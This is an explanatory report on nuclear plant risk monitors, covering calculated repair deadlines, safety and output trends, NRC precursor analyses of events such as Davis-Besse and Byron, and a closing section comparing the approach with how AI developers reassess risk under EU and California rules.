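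In June 2026, the NRC endorsed a related NEI method for using risk to evaluate changes to facilities that follow certain newer industry guides (NRC, 2026).

The timetable for the July proposal has slipped. In March, officials said they were on target to have the rules required by the executive order ready by 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). In July, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commissioners would probably review the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The proposal was still pending in late October. The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order instead covered the use of test data from government reactor projects (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

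### The operator's own model

The main objection to calculated completion times is that the operator uses its own model to extend its own repair deadlines. The operator saves money if the calculated risk is low, and it also maintains the data and assumptions behind the calculation. This can cause trouble even if nobody cheats, because maintenance staff will ask the analysts to check a deadline that seems too short, while an error that makes one too long may go unnoticed.

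The site whose notebook listed two diesel failures, while an industry database listed six, shows how this could happen. If the invented plant's diesels had the failure probabilities calculated earlier from those counts (0.023 and 0.050), the time to reach an ICDP of 10⁻⁵ with diesel A in maintenance would be:

- two failures: about 53 days
- six failures: about 26 days

The missing records would double the calculated time allowed for the repair to 53 days. The backstop would limit it to 30 days, so the plant would get only four days too many.

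This is the best reply to the objection. The 30-day backstop and the ban on using the programme after a loss of function work even if the PRA is wrong. But the backstop gives no protection when the calculated time is short. If the model gives 7.6 days and the true increase in risk is twice the calculated increase, the plant reaches the intended limit after 3.8 days, and nothing in the programme reveals the mistake.

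According to the NRC's model evaluation, most uncertain inputs make little difference to the result because they affect the risk with and without the equipment in a similar way. This is not always true of a completion time, which depends on the difference between those two risks. If grid failures at the invented plant were twice as frequent as the model assumes, the time to reach the limit with diesel A out would fall from 42 days to 21.

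The other safeguards depend on people checking the model. Peer reviewers and NRC staff examine it before approval, and a plant that identifies an important uncertainty can take extra precautions. After approval, the operator does most of the checking. One operator the NRC visited had put off updating its failure data partly because its staff were busy introducing calculated completion times.

NRC inspectors can look at individual extensions. According to NRC guidance for inspecting maintenance risk, approved plants may spend longer in configurations where one more failure could disable a safety function. If inspectors find a mistake in a calculated time, NRC analysts can rate its significance, as they do for other errors in managing maintenance risk. But inspectors see only a sample of the work, and they may arrive after the extension has ended.

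## Effects on safety, output and cost

American plants became more productive and, by most measures, safer as risk monitors spread. Weglian credits the Maintenance Rule and maintenance at power together with fewer unplanned outages, shorter refuelling outages and higher output. But much else changed at the plants then, and a large part of the improvement came before most plants had a monitor.

### Output and unplanned shutdowns

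Most of the long-term figures appear in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). NEI represents the operators and wrote the document to show that risk-informed regulation improves safety. Its data come mainly from the NRC and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators set up to assess and compare their plants.

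A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of the most it could produce. The median of a closely related measure, the capability factor, rose from 62.7 per cent in 1980 to 91.1 per cent in 2000. The average capacity factor has stayed at about 90 per cent or more since then and was 93.4 per cent in 2019, according to an NEI (2020) presentation. The average refuelling outage is now about a third as long as it was in the 1990s.

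Unplanned trips fell steeply as well:

| Year | Unplanned trips at all US reactors |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 |
| 1994 | 145 |
| 1998 | 80 |
| 2000 | 92 |
| 2010 | 77 |
| 2019 | 48 |

By 1994, when San Onofre began using its monitor, the number of trips had already fallen by half. It had fallen by 72 per cent by 1998, two years before the NRC made risk assessment compulsory. The later decline was slower, and happened partly because some reactors closed.

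NEI reports that every NRC and INPO indicator improved between 2000 and 2020, including INPO's measure of safety system performance. About 75 per cent of plants were in the best of the NRC's five performance categories in the first year of its present oversight system, and all of them were at the end of 2019. However, the NRC had set the limits for many of its indicators so that about 95 per cent of plants would pass at 1997–98 levels of performance, so those indicators are of little use for comparing good plants.

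Some of the extra output did not come from monitors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, counted 38 American reactors that had to shut down for at least a year in the 27 years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In a fleet of about 100, each reactor that avoids such a shutdown adds almost a percentage point to that year's average. Outages also became shorter because 75 plants used risk studies to justify testing their containment buildings for leaks less often. That saved most plants about three days, according to *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives*, a 2008 paper for EPRI by Gaertner, Canavan and True.

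### The fall in calculated risk

Gaertner and colleagues also reported that the industry's average CDF fell from just under 10⁻⁴ per year in 1992 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in 2000 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ in 2005. According to NEI, it has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s.

The steepest decline came just after 1992, when plants completed the risk studies that the NRC had requested and repaired the worst weaknesses. Markley (2001), in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, passed an earlier EPRI paper to the NRC's advisory committee. The EPRI paper describes a plant where a burst cooling-water pipe could have flooded the turbine building and disabled most of the emergency pumps. Finding this weakness required a PRA but not a risk monitor. The owner sealed openings, strengthened watertight doors, and added alarms and valve controls, and the plant's total CDF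 fell by a factor of about 30.

Average CDF can also fall when nothing at the plants has changed. Gaertner and colleagues list better models among the causes of the decline. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* points out that early analysts lacked much of the guidance and failure data that their successors use. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) says that differences in assumptions and scope usually rule out comparisons between plants. A plant's 1992 study can differ from its current one in the same ways. EPRI's average covers only accidents that start with failures inside the plant, so it leaves out most of the risk from fires and earthquakes.

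One way round this problem is to keep the model fixed and change only the data. Gaertner and colleagues did this with one NRC model and found a fourfold fall in CDF. NEI later repeated the exercise with NRC models of six common reactor types, comparing current data with data from before the risk-informed programmes:

| Data changed | Average improvement in CDF | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 4.3 times | 2.7 to 6.8 |
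| Frequency of initiating events | 3.0 times | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| Reliability of components | 2.1 times | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| Reliability and time out of service | 1.9 times | 1.3 to 2.6 |

This is better evidence than the industry average, but even new data can reflect revised estimates. In the EPRI exercise, the contribution from large pipe breaks in the reactor's cooling system fell by a factor of 14. No American power reactor has ever had such a break, so the fall must come from revised estimates. The contribution from grid failures, which do happen, fell by only half.

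Neither exercise can measure the main benefit of a risk monitor, which is helping planners avoid scheduling risky jobs at the same time. The models use yearly averages, which may be the same whether or not the jobs overlap.

### Studies that credit risk assessment

Kadak and Matsuo (2007), in *The nuclear industry's transition to risk-informed regulation and operation*, studied 20 years of change in the United States. They found that utilities that used risk information in their operations improved dramatically on INPO's indicators, and that the added flexibility did not make their plants less safe than those run on prescriptive rules.

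Two things weaken this as evidence for monitors. The utilities chose whether to adopt the approach, and well-managed ones may be quicker both to adopt new methods and to improve for other reasons. INPO's indicators also mix safety with output, so a plant that shortens its refuelling outage scores better on capability factor even if its safety stays the same.

The 2001 EPRI paper presented the fall in core damage frequency alongside improvements in plant performance from 1992 to 2000. It reported that the trip rate fell by more than a factor of four and the rate of significant safety events by a factor of ten. NEI's count of trips fell only from 203 to 92 over the same period, so the two organizations probably define a trip differently. Markley, an engineer on the advisory committee's staff, said the paper "appears to promote the notion" of a direct link between using risk information and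 performing better. Apostolakis saw no need for the committee to comment.

The same paper contains one comparison that comes closer to testing configuration risk management. Staff at one site refuelled two similar reactors one after the other, following essentially the same plan. The first outage took about 35 days. Using what they had learned about risk from the first, staff completed the second in 32 days with about 22 per cent less total risk. However, the reduction in risk was calculated, and the crews had just practised the work, which may have helped.

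In *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, Blanco, Caro and Corbett (2019) analysed more than 25,000 monthly event reports from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. Operators responded to the NRC's request for risk studies at different times, so Blanco and colleagues could compare each reactor before and after it submitted its PRA, while allowing for trends over time. They found 8 to 27 per cent fewer safety-related disruptions per month after submission.

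Researchers suggest that a PRA helped staff learn from failures, since repeated problems became 42 per cent less frequent. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* reports that repeated problems fell from 4.5 to 1.8 per cent of all events. It also attributes most of the total decline in events to this drop, but its percentages do not support that. With the 12 per cent fall in events that the article reports, 100 events would become 88, and repeated problems would drop from 4.5 to 1.6, which is only about a quarter of the decline.

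The study ends before the large wave of plant sales, so those sales cannot explain its results. It tests whether doing a PRA helps, but does not directly test the effect of solving the model every day. The same method could be used to study risk monitors, because plants introduced them in different years.

EPRI tried to develop a way to judge whether a plant's risk management works. *Assessing Nuclear Power Plant Risk Management Effectiveness* (2004) uses surveys, interviews and observation to check whether a plant carries out the activities that should control risk. EPRI had applied the method only in a limited form at one site. The method shows the safety benefit qualitatively and does not measure how many accidents or equipment failures the activities prevent.

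### Plant sales and other explanations

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities still owned every American power reactor. Most could recover their costs from customers regardless of how well their reactors ran. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and by 2007 utilities had sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that earned money only from the power they sold. The NRC made risk assessment compulsory in the middle of this period.

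Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. In a preliminary version, Davis and Wolfram (2011) describe the data as a monthly record of every US reactor over 40 years. The gains were largest in spring and autumn, when most plants refuel. Consolidation left three companies with more than a third of nuclear capacity, but it explained very little of the increase.

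The draft also reports fewer automatic shutdowns at the reactors that were sold. The result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.09), but it rules out an increase of more than 5 per cent.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, looked at safety more closely by comparing the change at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. Safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a general audience, Hausman lists fewer initiating events, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses to workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Hausman's explanation is that an owner who sells power at market prices loses a great deal of money when a safety problem shuts the plant,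 provided a strict regulator is ready to shut it.

These results show that ownership mattered, but they do not rule out an effect from monitors. Every reactor came under the same rule on the same day, so the comparison would miss most of the rule's effect. New owners may also have used their monitors more actively to move work out of refuelling outages, in which case the monitors account for part of the 10 per cent.

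Better incentives can raise output without any risk model. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal-fired plants into separate companies that remained state-owned. Forced outages fell by 25 per cent and availability rose by 10 per cent.

The sales cannot explain the improvement before 1999 either. Some of it may have come from earlier incentive schemes, which covered 60 reactors by the end of 1990, although studies at the time found mixed results. Wolak and Taylor give much of the credit for the industry's risk record to INPO, which monitors plants closely and gives their owners strong reasons to reduce risk.

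### What event counts cannot show

Even a full explanation of trips and outages would not show whether a severe accident had become less likely. From 2000 to 2019, about 100 American reactors accumulated roughly 2,000 reactor-years without core damage. The chance of such a record would have been 82 per cent if the true CDF had been 10⁻⁴ per year throughout, and 98 per cent if it had been 10⁻⁵. The record is consistent with both values, so it can't confirm a tenfold fall.

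Minor events happen often enough to show a trend, but severe events may not follow it. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) examines losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. Incidents became much rarer, but the distribution of their size did not change significantly, so an incident that did occur was about as likely as before to be very costly.

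Counts also depend on what staff notice and report. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) had more than 19,000 reported safety events from French reactors, but analysed only the types that plants always detect and declare. In the United States, NEI proposed in a 2026 white paper, on file at the NRC, to drop the indicator for unplanned trips with complications, partly because it duplicates other oversight. Dropping it would remove one source of data.

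### Is maintenance at power worth the risk?

The objection to maintenance at power is that it removes safety equipment from service just when the plant may need it. A reactor also produces far more decay heat just after running at full power than after weeks of shutdown. Longer completion times add to the exposure by allowing equipment to stay out of service longer. Gaertner and colleagues report that many plants obtained 14 days instead of three for a diesel generator, which let them move diesel overhauls out of the refuelling outage.

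Supporters reply that the work has to happen at some point, and that a shut-down reactor needs its diesels too. Vogtle lost its cooling during an outage while one of its two diesels was in maintenance. Scheduling the overhaul outside the outage keeps both diesels available during it and leaves planners fewer jobs to coordinate. Supporters also argue that the work makes equipment more reliable.

That last benefit is not automatic. In *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, Lochbaum (2016) recalls that in the 1980s some routine jobs, such as replacing gaskets, caused working equipment to break down soon afterwards. Lochbaum, a frequent critic of the NRC who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the Maintenance Rule the best thing the agency did in his nearly 40 years in the industry. He praises it for making operators check whether their maintenance works. They can benefit from these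 checks whether or not they do the work at power.

The NEI exercise gives the most direct evidence on the trade-off. Equipment spent slightly more time out of service for tests and maintenance, mainly because of longer completion times and more work at power. Better component reliability alone would have reduced CDF by a factor of 2.1, but the extra time out of service lowered this to 1.9, leaving CDF about 10 per cent higher. The gain was much larger than the loss, but the data do not show how much of the gain came from doing maintenance at power and how much from better maintenance in general.

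The balance also depends on how long the equipment is out. Suppose that the invented two-diesel plant moves the yearly maintenance on both diesels from the outage to normal operation, and never works on both at once. The last column shows how much all the diesels' failure probabilities, including the shared one, would have to fall to cancel the added risk:

| Time out for each diesel | Added to average CDF | Fall in failure probabilities needed |
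|---|---|---|
| 4 days a year | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year | about 20 per cent |
| 14 days a year | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year | about 50 per cent |

At one large plant in the 2001 EPRI paper, the probability that a diesel would fail to start fell by a factor of 20. The PRA showed only a fivefold improvement because its analysts combined the new records with the old ones, but this still cut the plant's core damage frequency by nearly 35 per cent.

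The calculation leaves out the reduction in risk during the outage, which could determine whether moving the work lowers total risk. In the NRC's 1997 estimates, shutdown CDF was 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year with minimal precautions and 2 × 10⁻⁶ with thorough ones. If the invented plant were at the higher figure, cutting its shutdown risk by less than a tenth would offset the risk added by 14 days of work on each diesel, but at the lower figure, even removing all the shutdown risk would not be enough. The case for moving work out of the outage is therefore weakest at plants that already manage their outages well. A plant needs a shutdown PRA to make this comparison.

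### Costs

Published cost estimates mostly cover the PRA rather than the monitor that runs on it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Blanco and colleagues estimated that a PRA cost $329,000 to $988,000 in 2001 dollars and that operators' production costs fell by $20.6 million. The saving is at least 20 times the cost, but it depends on the same before-and-after comparison as the fall in disruptions. The cost also looks low for a detailed model. The IAEA estimates that a Level 1 PRA takes at least 96 person-months to build, so even $988,000 would cover at most about $10,300 per person-month.

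For a plant that already has a PRA, the main continuing expense is staff. The IAEA suggested four to seven specialists. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, they would cost $0.8 million to $1.4 million a year, excluding software licences and the time planners and operators spend using the monitor.

Davis and Wolfram's draft uses a typical electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour and a fuel cost of $7. At those prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1.3 million a day after fuel. The specialists would therefore pay for themselves if their work added about one day of operation a year through shorter outages or avoided shutdowns.

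Occasionally the saving is far larger. After one of the South Texas Project's diesel generators failed catastrophically, manufacturers had to make many of the replacement parts specially because they were obsolete. The plant used its configuration risk management programme to support a request for more time, brought in temporary generators and postponed other maintenance. The NRC allowed 99 more days for the repair, and the reactor stayed at full power. At the prices above, 99 days of output from a 1,000-megawatt reactor would be worth about $126 million after fuel costs.

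## What risk monitors miss

A plant that uses a risk monitor to plan work or justify a longer repair depends on a model of the plant and a list of the equipment that is out of service. Analysts know how to look for some errors, such as those from discarded cut sets or an out-of-date model. Other errors are harder to spot because the screen looks normal. Equipment may have failed without anyone knowing, or an accident may begin in a way the model does not include. Analysts can usually determine the size of the error only after an event, when they recalculate the risk with what they have learned.

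### Calculating the risk afterwards

The NRC does this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review group recommended in 1978 that the agency apply PRA methods to operating events, and the NRC set up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory reviews 100 to 200 event reports from operators each year and screens out about 85 per cent. NRC analysts examine the rest and, where necessary, adjust the agency's own model of the plant to match what happened.

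If equipment was degraded but the reactor kept running, analysts calculate the incremental core damage probability (ICDP) for the whole time the equipment could not have worked. If the reactor tripped or the plant lost its grid supply, they calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have led to core damage. A result of at least 10⁻⁶ generally makes the event a precursor, although the threshold for trips can be higher. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 10⁻⁴ or above and "significant" at 10⁻³ or above. Unlike the agency's ratings of violations, the calculation includes everything that was out of service at the time, whether or not anyone was at fault.

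The CCDP calculation treats the event as certain, so a high CCDP does not prove that a monitor was wrong. At the invented two-diesel plant, a grid failure with both diesels available has a CCDP of 0.0019 × 0.1, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, even though the monitor would have shown green beforehand.

### A defect nobody had found

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant now applying to calculate its own repair deadlines, began a refuelling outage on 16 February 2002, according to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Staff inspected the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's head, or lid, and found three leaking. Around one of them, corrosion had removed the head's structural steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres). The operator concluded that this nozzle had probably been leaking for six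 to eight years.

Later that year, staff found two more defects. After a large leak, the emergency pumps eventually draw water from a sump in the containment building, and loose paint and insulation could have blocked its screen. Debris in the water could also have damaged the high-pressure injection pumps. Both defects dated from construction or first start-up.

A monitor would have shown normal risk throughout, because nobody had marked any of this equipment as unavailable. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) shows how far the usual inputs were from the agency's later estimates:

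| Input | Standard NRC model | Estimate for the year before discovery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss of coolant, per year | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 6,000 |
| Medium loss of coolant, per year | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 | 375 |
| Small loss of coolant, per year | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 340 |
| Sump fails after a large loss and operators cannot recover | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.16 | 3,200 |

With the standard values, a large loss of coolant followed by sump failure has a frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, low enough for many programs to discard. With the later estimates, its probability over the year is 4.8 × 10⁻³, which is most of the total ICDP of 6 × 10⁻³ that the NRC estimated.

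The total is uncertain because experts had to judge how fast the cavity had grown, and sensitivity studies gave results from a few thousandths to several hundredths, depending mainly on the sump. But the defects were clearly much worse together. With a sound vessel head, the NRC's best estimates for the sump problem alone were in the 10⁻⁶ range.

The regulator had not noticed the problem either. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, recalls that in April 2002 the NRC named Davis-Besse one of the country's best-performing plants and, on the same day, reported that the corrosion there had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

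### A failure the model did not include

On 30 January 2012, an insulator broke in the switchyard at Byron Unit 2 in Illinois and cut off one of the three phases of its grid supply. The reactor tripped automatically. If a plant loses its grid supply completely, relays detect the low voltage, disconnect the safety equipment from the grid and start the diesel generators. At Byron and its sister station Braidwood, two relays on each safety bus had to respond together, and according to an NRC event notice, the loss of either of two phases would not trigger both. The safety equipment therefore stayed connected to a supply that could not run it. Its pumps stopped, and the diesel generators did not take over, although both were in working order.

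After about eight minutes, operators opened the breakers by hand and the diesels picked up the load. They had about 13 minutes before the seals on the reactor coolant pumps would have been at risk, according to Correia (2013) in *Transmittal of Final Byron Station Unit 2 Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*. In the NRC's model, the seals then have a 20 per cent chance of failing and leaking coolant. Even after a seal failure, operators would have had about four hours to restore power, as long as the diesel-driven feedwater pump kept working.

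The NRC's best estimate of the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) was 1 × 10⁻⁴. This estimate depends heavily on the chance that operators would fail to open the breakers in time, and plant PRAs had not analysed that action. Other methods of estimating human error gave results from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³, a 150-fold range.

Before the insulator broke, a monitor could correctly have shown the grid and both diesels as available, but it would still have left out a way to lose power that existed every day. If such a fault happens once in 100 reactor-years, the omission would understate a plant's CDF by 10⁻⁶ per year at the best estimate, which is minor, and by 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year at the top of the range, which is more than the invented plant's entire baseline.

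Power Magazine reported that the NRC issued a bulletin about the flaw on 27 July 2012. About a decade later, at least one operator had still not assessed the flaw for its PRA.

### Storms, fires and neighbouring reactors

A monitor's severe-weather setting typically raises the chance of a grid failure, but a storm can also threaten the diesels needed when the grid fails. On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of up to about 130 miles per hour damaged all six grid connections at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both diesels started and supplied the safety equipment for about 25 hours, but storm debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one of them, and operators had to bypass the strainer. The other diesel's strainer was also collecting debris.

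Staff had 71 minutes between the severe weather watch and the loss of the grid, so they could have entered the storm in a monitor. But NRC analysts had to change the model to represent the event properly. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2021) describes how they raised the probability that both strainers would clog together, then added the operators' ability to bypass the strainers and a firewater pump that could have supplied the reactor. The resulting conditional core damage probability (CCDP) was 8 × 10⁻⁴. It would have been about ten times higher without the portable equipment that American plants acquired after Fukushima.

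The NRC's own models have gaps too. Most leave out fires or floods inside the plant, or both. When analysts first assessed a failed residual heat removal pump at Farley in Alabama, they calculated an ICDP of around 5 × 10⁻⁷, below the precursor threshold. The NRC acknowledged that including fire, which the model did not cover, could change that conclusion. The agency later settled the case with a green rating.

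CDF is a figure for one reactor, which creates a problem at sites with several. When a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC calculated an ICDP of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Unit 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Unit 2, and the programme counted two precursors. Adding the figures gives the expected number of extra core damage accidents at the site, but not the chance that both reactors would be in trouble at the same time and need the same staff and portable pumps. The stator drop at Arkansas Nuclear One showed that one accident can disturb two reactors. A second reactor can also help by supplying power, and Hunter attributes part of the high result at Duane Arnold to the lack of one.

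### When the recorded status is wrong

On 13 May 2024, one of the two residual heat removal trains at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee was out of service for planned maintenance when a control room operator closed a valve by mistake and disabled the other train. The plant had neither train until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. During that time, a risk monitor set up for the planned work would have shown one train as available.

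The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) also describes a test at Hatch 1 in Georgia that revealed an open electrical link in a steam-driven cooling system, where the link should have been closed. Inspectors found that the plant had exceeded the time its licence allowed for restoring the system. The NRC rated both mistakes green. In both cases, staff were mistaken about the state of the plant and could only have entered what they believed into a risk monitor, though neither is a recorded case of a wrong entry.

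Much longer delays occur when standby equipment fails between tests. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 involved degraded equipment, and the exposure times ranged from 92 days to a year. A monitor shows such an outage only from the day staff discover it.

The NRC gives the example of a diesel that fails its monthly test and turns out to have been unable to run since the last one. For five days of that month, the other diesel was in planned maintenance. At the invented plant, with a 30-day month, the ICDP would be:

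| Period | From the monitor at the time | Calculated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days with B failed but nobody aware of it | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 days with A in maintenance as well | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Whole month | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The later figure is about 45 times higher, but the comparison is partly misleading. The monitor's 3 per cent failure probability for diesel B already includes the chance that B has failed unnoticed since its last test. If the failure data are right, the monitor's results will be too low in a few months, slightly too high in the others, and correct on average. The errors at Davis-Besse and Byron would not have averaged out, because the models did not include those faults.

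### Heysham 2 and Torness

In August 2022, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found more ordinary problems when it inspected ESOP, the risk monitor used at Heysham 2 and Torness. ONR's *Heysham 2* (2022) reports that the software had faults, but that staff knew about them and had suitable workarounds. Staff used the monitor every day to comply with operating limits and plan work, and sometimes to justify treating an urgent repair as normal maintenance. The inspector found them experienced and confident, and gave Heysham 2 a green rating.

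The more serious finding was that the station's procedures relied on ESOP in some plant states outside the scope of its PRA. Even when staff enter the data carefully, results for those states come from a model built for other conditions. ONR opened a low-level regulatory issue but did not name the states. Shutdown is one possibility, since ONR's *Assessment of the Heysham 2 and Torness third periodic safety review (PSR3)* (2020) describes the stations' PRAs for shutdown and fire as pilot studies.

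The software faults were part of the reason the latest PRA was not in use at Torness. In its March 2023 report on the station, ONR also wanted the operator, EDF, to make sure that enough specialists would be available to support ESOP until the station closes.

EDF had already started a project to upgrade the software at both stations, but there appears to be no public record that it has finished. In October 2023, an international team found a related weakness at Heysham 2. The station was slow to complete plant modifications and update the documents, and errors in plant configuration were increasing. IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2026) records that the station had resolved this by January 2026. Updating documents promptly makes it easier to keep a PRA up to date, but it does not repair the monitor's software or widen the PRA's scope.

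### Ten years of precursors

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The ten in 2024 came from 165 event reports and one inspection finding. Six of the ten involved emergency diesels or their ventilation, counting one diesel at Susquehanna twice because it affected two reactors. Davis-Besse is still the most recent significant precursor.

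Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the number of precursors over the decade, and concluded that plants manage risk effectively and that risk-informed programmes show no sign of adding to it. There were too few events to place much confidence in these conclusions. Two losses of grid power, one of them at Duane Arnold, account for about 65 per cent of the calculated risk from all 74 precursors, so a single bad storm could substantially change the total. Diesel failures also produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record from 1990–92.

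The programme can also miss events, because analysts look back no more than a year for overlapping failures and operators do not usually have to report the loss of a single train. An NRC policy paper from about 2004 described the programme as only a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that PRAs predict.

### Remedies and their gaps

Besides calculating risk, plant staff check defence in depth by counting the remaining ways to perform each safety function. This helps protect the plant when the model underestimates the risk from a combination of outages, but the count depends on what staff know about the equipment. They would have counted two trains of emergency cooling at Davis-Besse, although both depended on the same sump, and two working diesels at Byron.

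NRC analysts make a similar qualitative check for hazards outside the model. If a cooling system has failed and the model omits fire, they look for likely fires that would disable the other systems that can do the same job. They can often tell whether fire matters, but not exactly how much risk it adds. They need an existing fire study to do this.

In a sensitivity study, analysts change an uncertain input and solve the model again to see how much the result changes. At Byron, this showed that the CCDP depended heavily on one human error probability. Before an event, however, analysts can vary only what is already in the model, and they normally keep to plausible values. An analyst in 2001 would probably not have multiplied the frequency of a large loss of coolant by 6,000.

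A plant can also leave a margin, for instance by taking precautions at a tenth of the ICDP limit. This covers moderate errors in the data but not the 45-fold difference in the diesel example. It would not have helped at Davis-Besse, because the calculated increase in risk was zero.

Spare equipment is a more robust margin because it can work whatever the cause of the accident. The portable pumps and generators at Duane Arnold reduced the calculated risk tenfold, although they were not designed for clogged strainers. Portable equipment is less dependable than permanent equipment, and staff need time to move and connect it. Early industry data suggested that portable diesel generators were three to ten times as likely to fail to start as permanent ones, so Hunter tripled the failure rates in the model.

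Hidden defects have to be found by inspection and testing, as the cavity at Davis-Besse was, because none of these measures detects them. Testing a standby pump twice as often halves the average time that a failure goes unnoticed, but some tests take the equipment out of service while they run. Tests also find only the faults they are designed to detect. The relays at Byron could have passed every test of their intended function and still not have responded to the loss of one phase.

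## Applying the approach to deployed AI systems

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, keeps changing after its developer first assesses its risks. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or open it to more users, and a safeguard may temporarily fail. The European Union and California now expect the largest developers to reassess risk after some of these changes, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a risk report every few months. Calculations that track an AI system's state from day to day, as a risk monitor does for a plant, are still mostly proposals. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, knew of no probabilistic framework that estimates, monitors and controls an AI system's risk throughout its working life and also traces that risk to its likely sources.

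### Rules on when to reassess

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to the most capable models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must fully assess the model's risks and give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report explaining why those risks are acceptable.

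The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, or something else seriously weakens the explanation, the company has to update the report. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.

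If the company makes the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. Its most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, except in cases such as when a model has not changed. Between full assessments, the company runs quicker tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training or a wider release. It reviews its whole safety framework at least once a year.

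California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies more on publication. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, on another reasonable schedule they specify. Brookings adds that developers must review their safety frameworks every year and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

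The two sets of rules treat three common changes as follows:

| Change | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | New assessment before release if the change is material | Published report before release if the version is new or substantially modified |
| New tool permission | New assessment before release if it materially changes what the model can do | Published report only if it amounts to a substantial modification |
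| Safeguard offline by accident | Updated report within a reasonable time if the case for release no longer holds | Incident report if it leads to a critical safety incident |

Both cover slow changes better than fast ones. If a safeguard fails in the morning and works again by the evening, the developer may never have to work out how much risk the failure added.

### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July. One section discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and its safeguards before the next one arrives.

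Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its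 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

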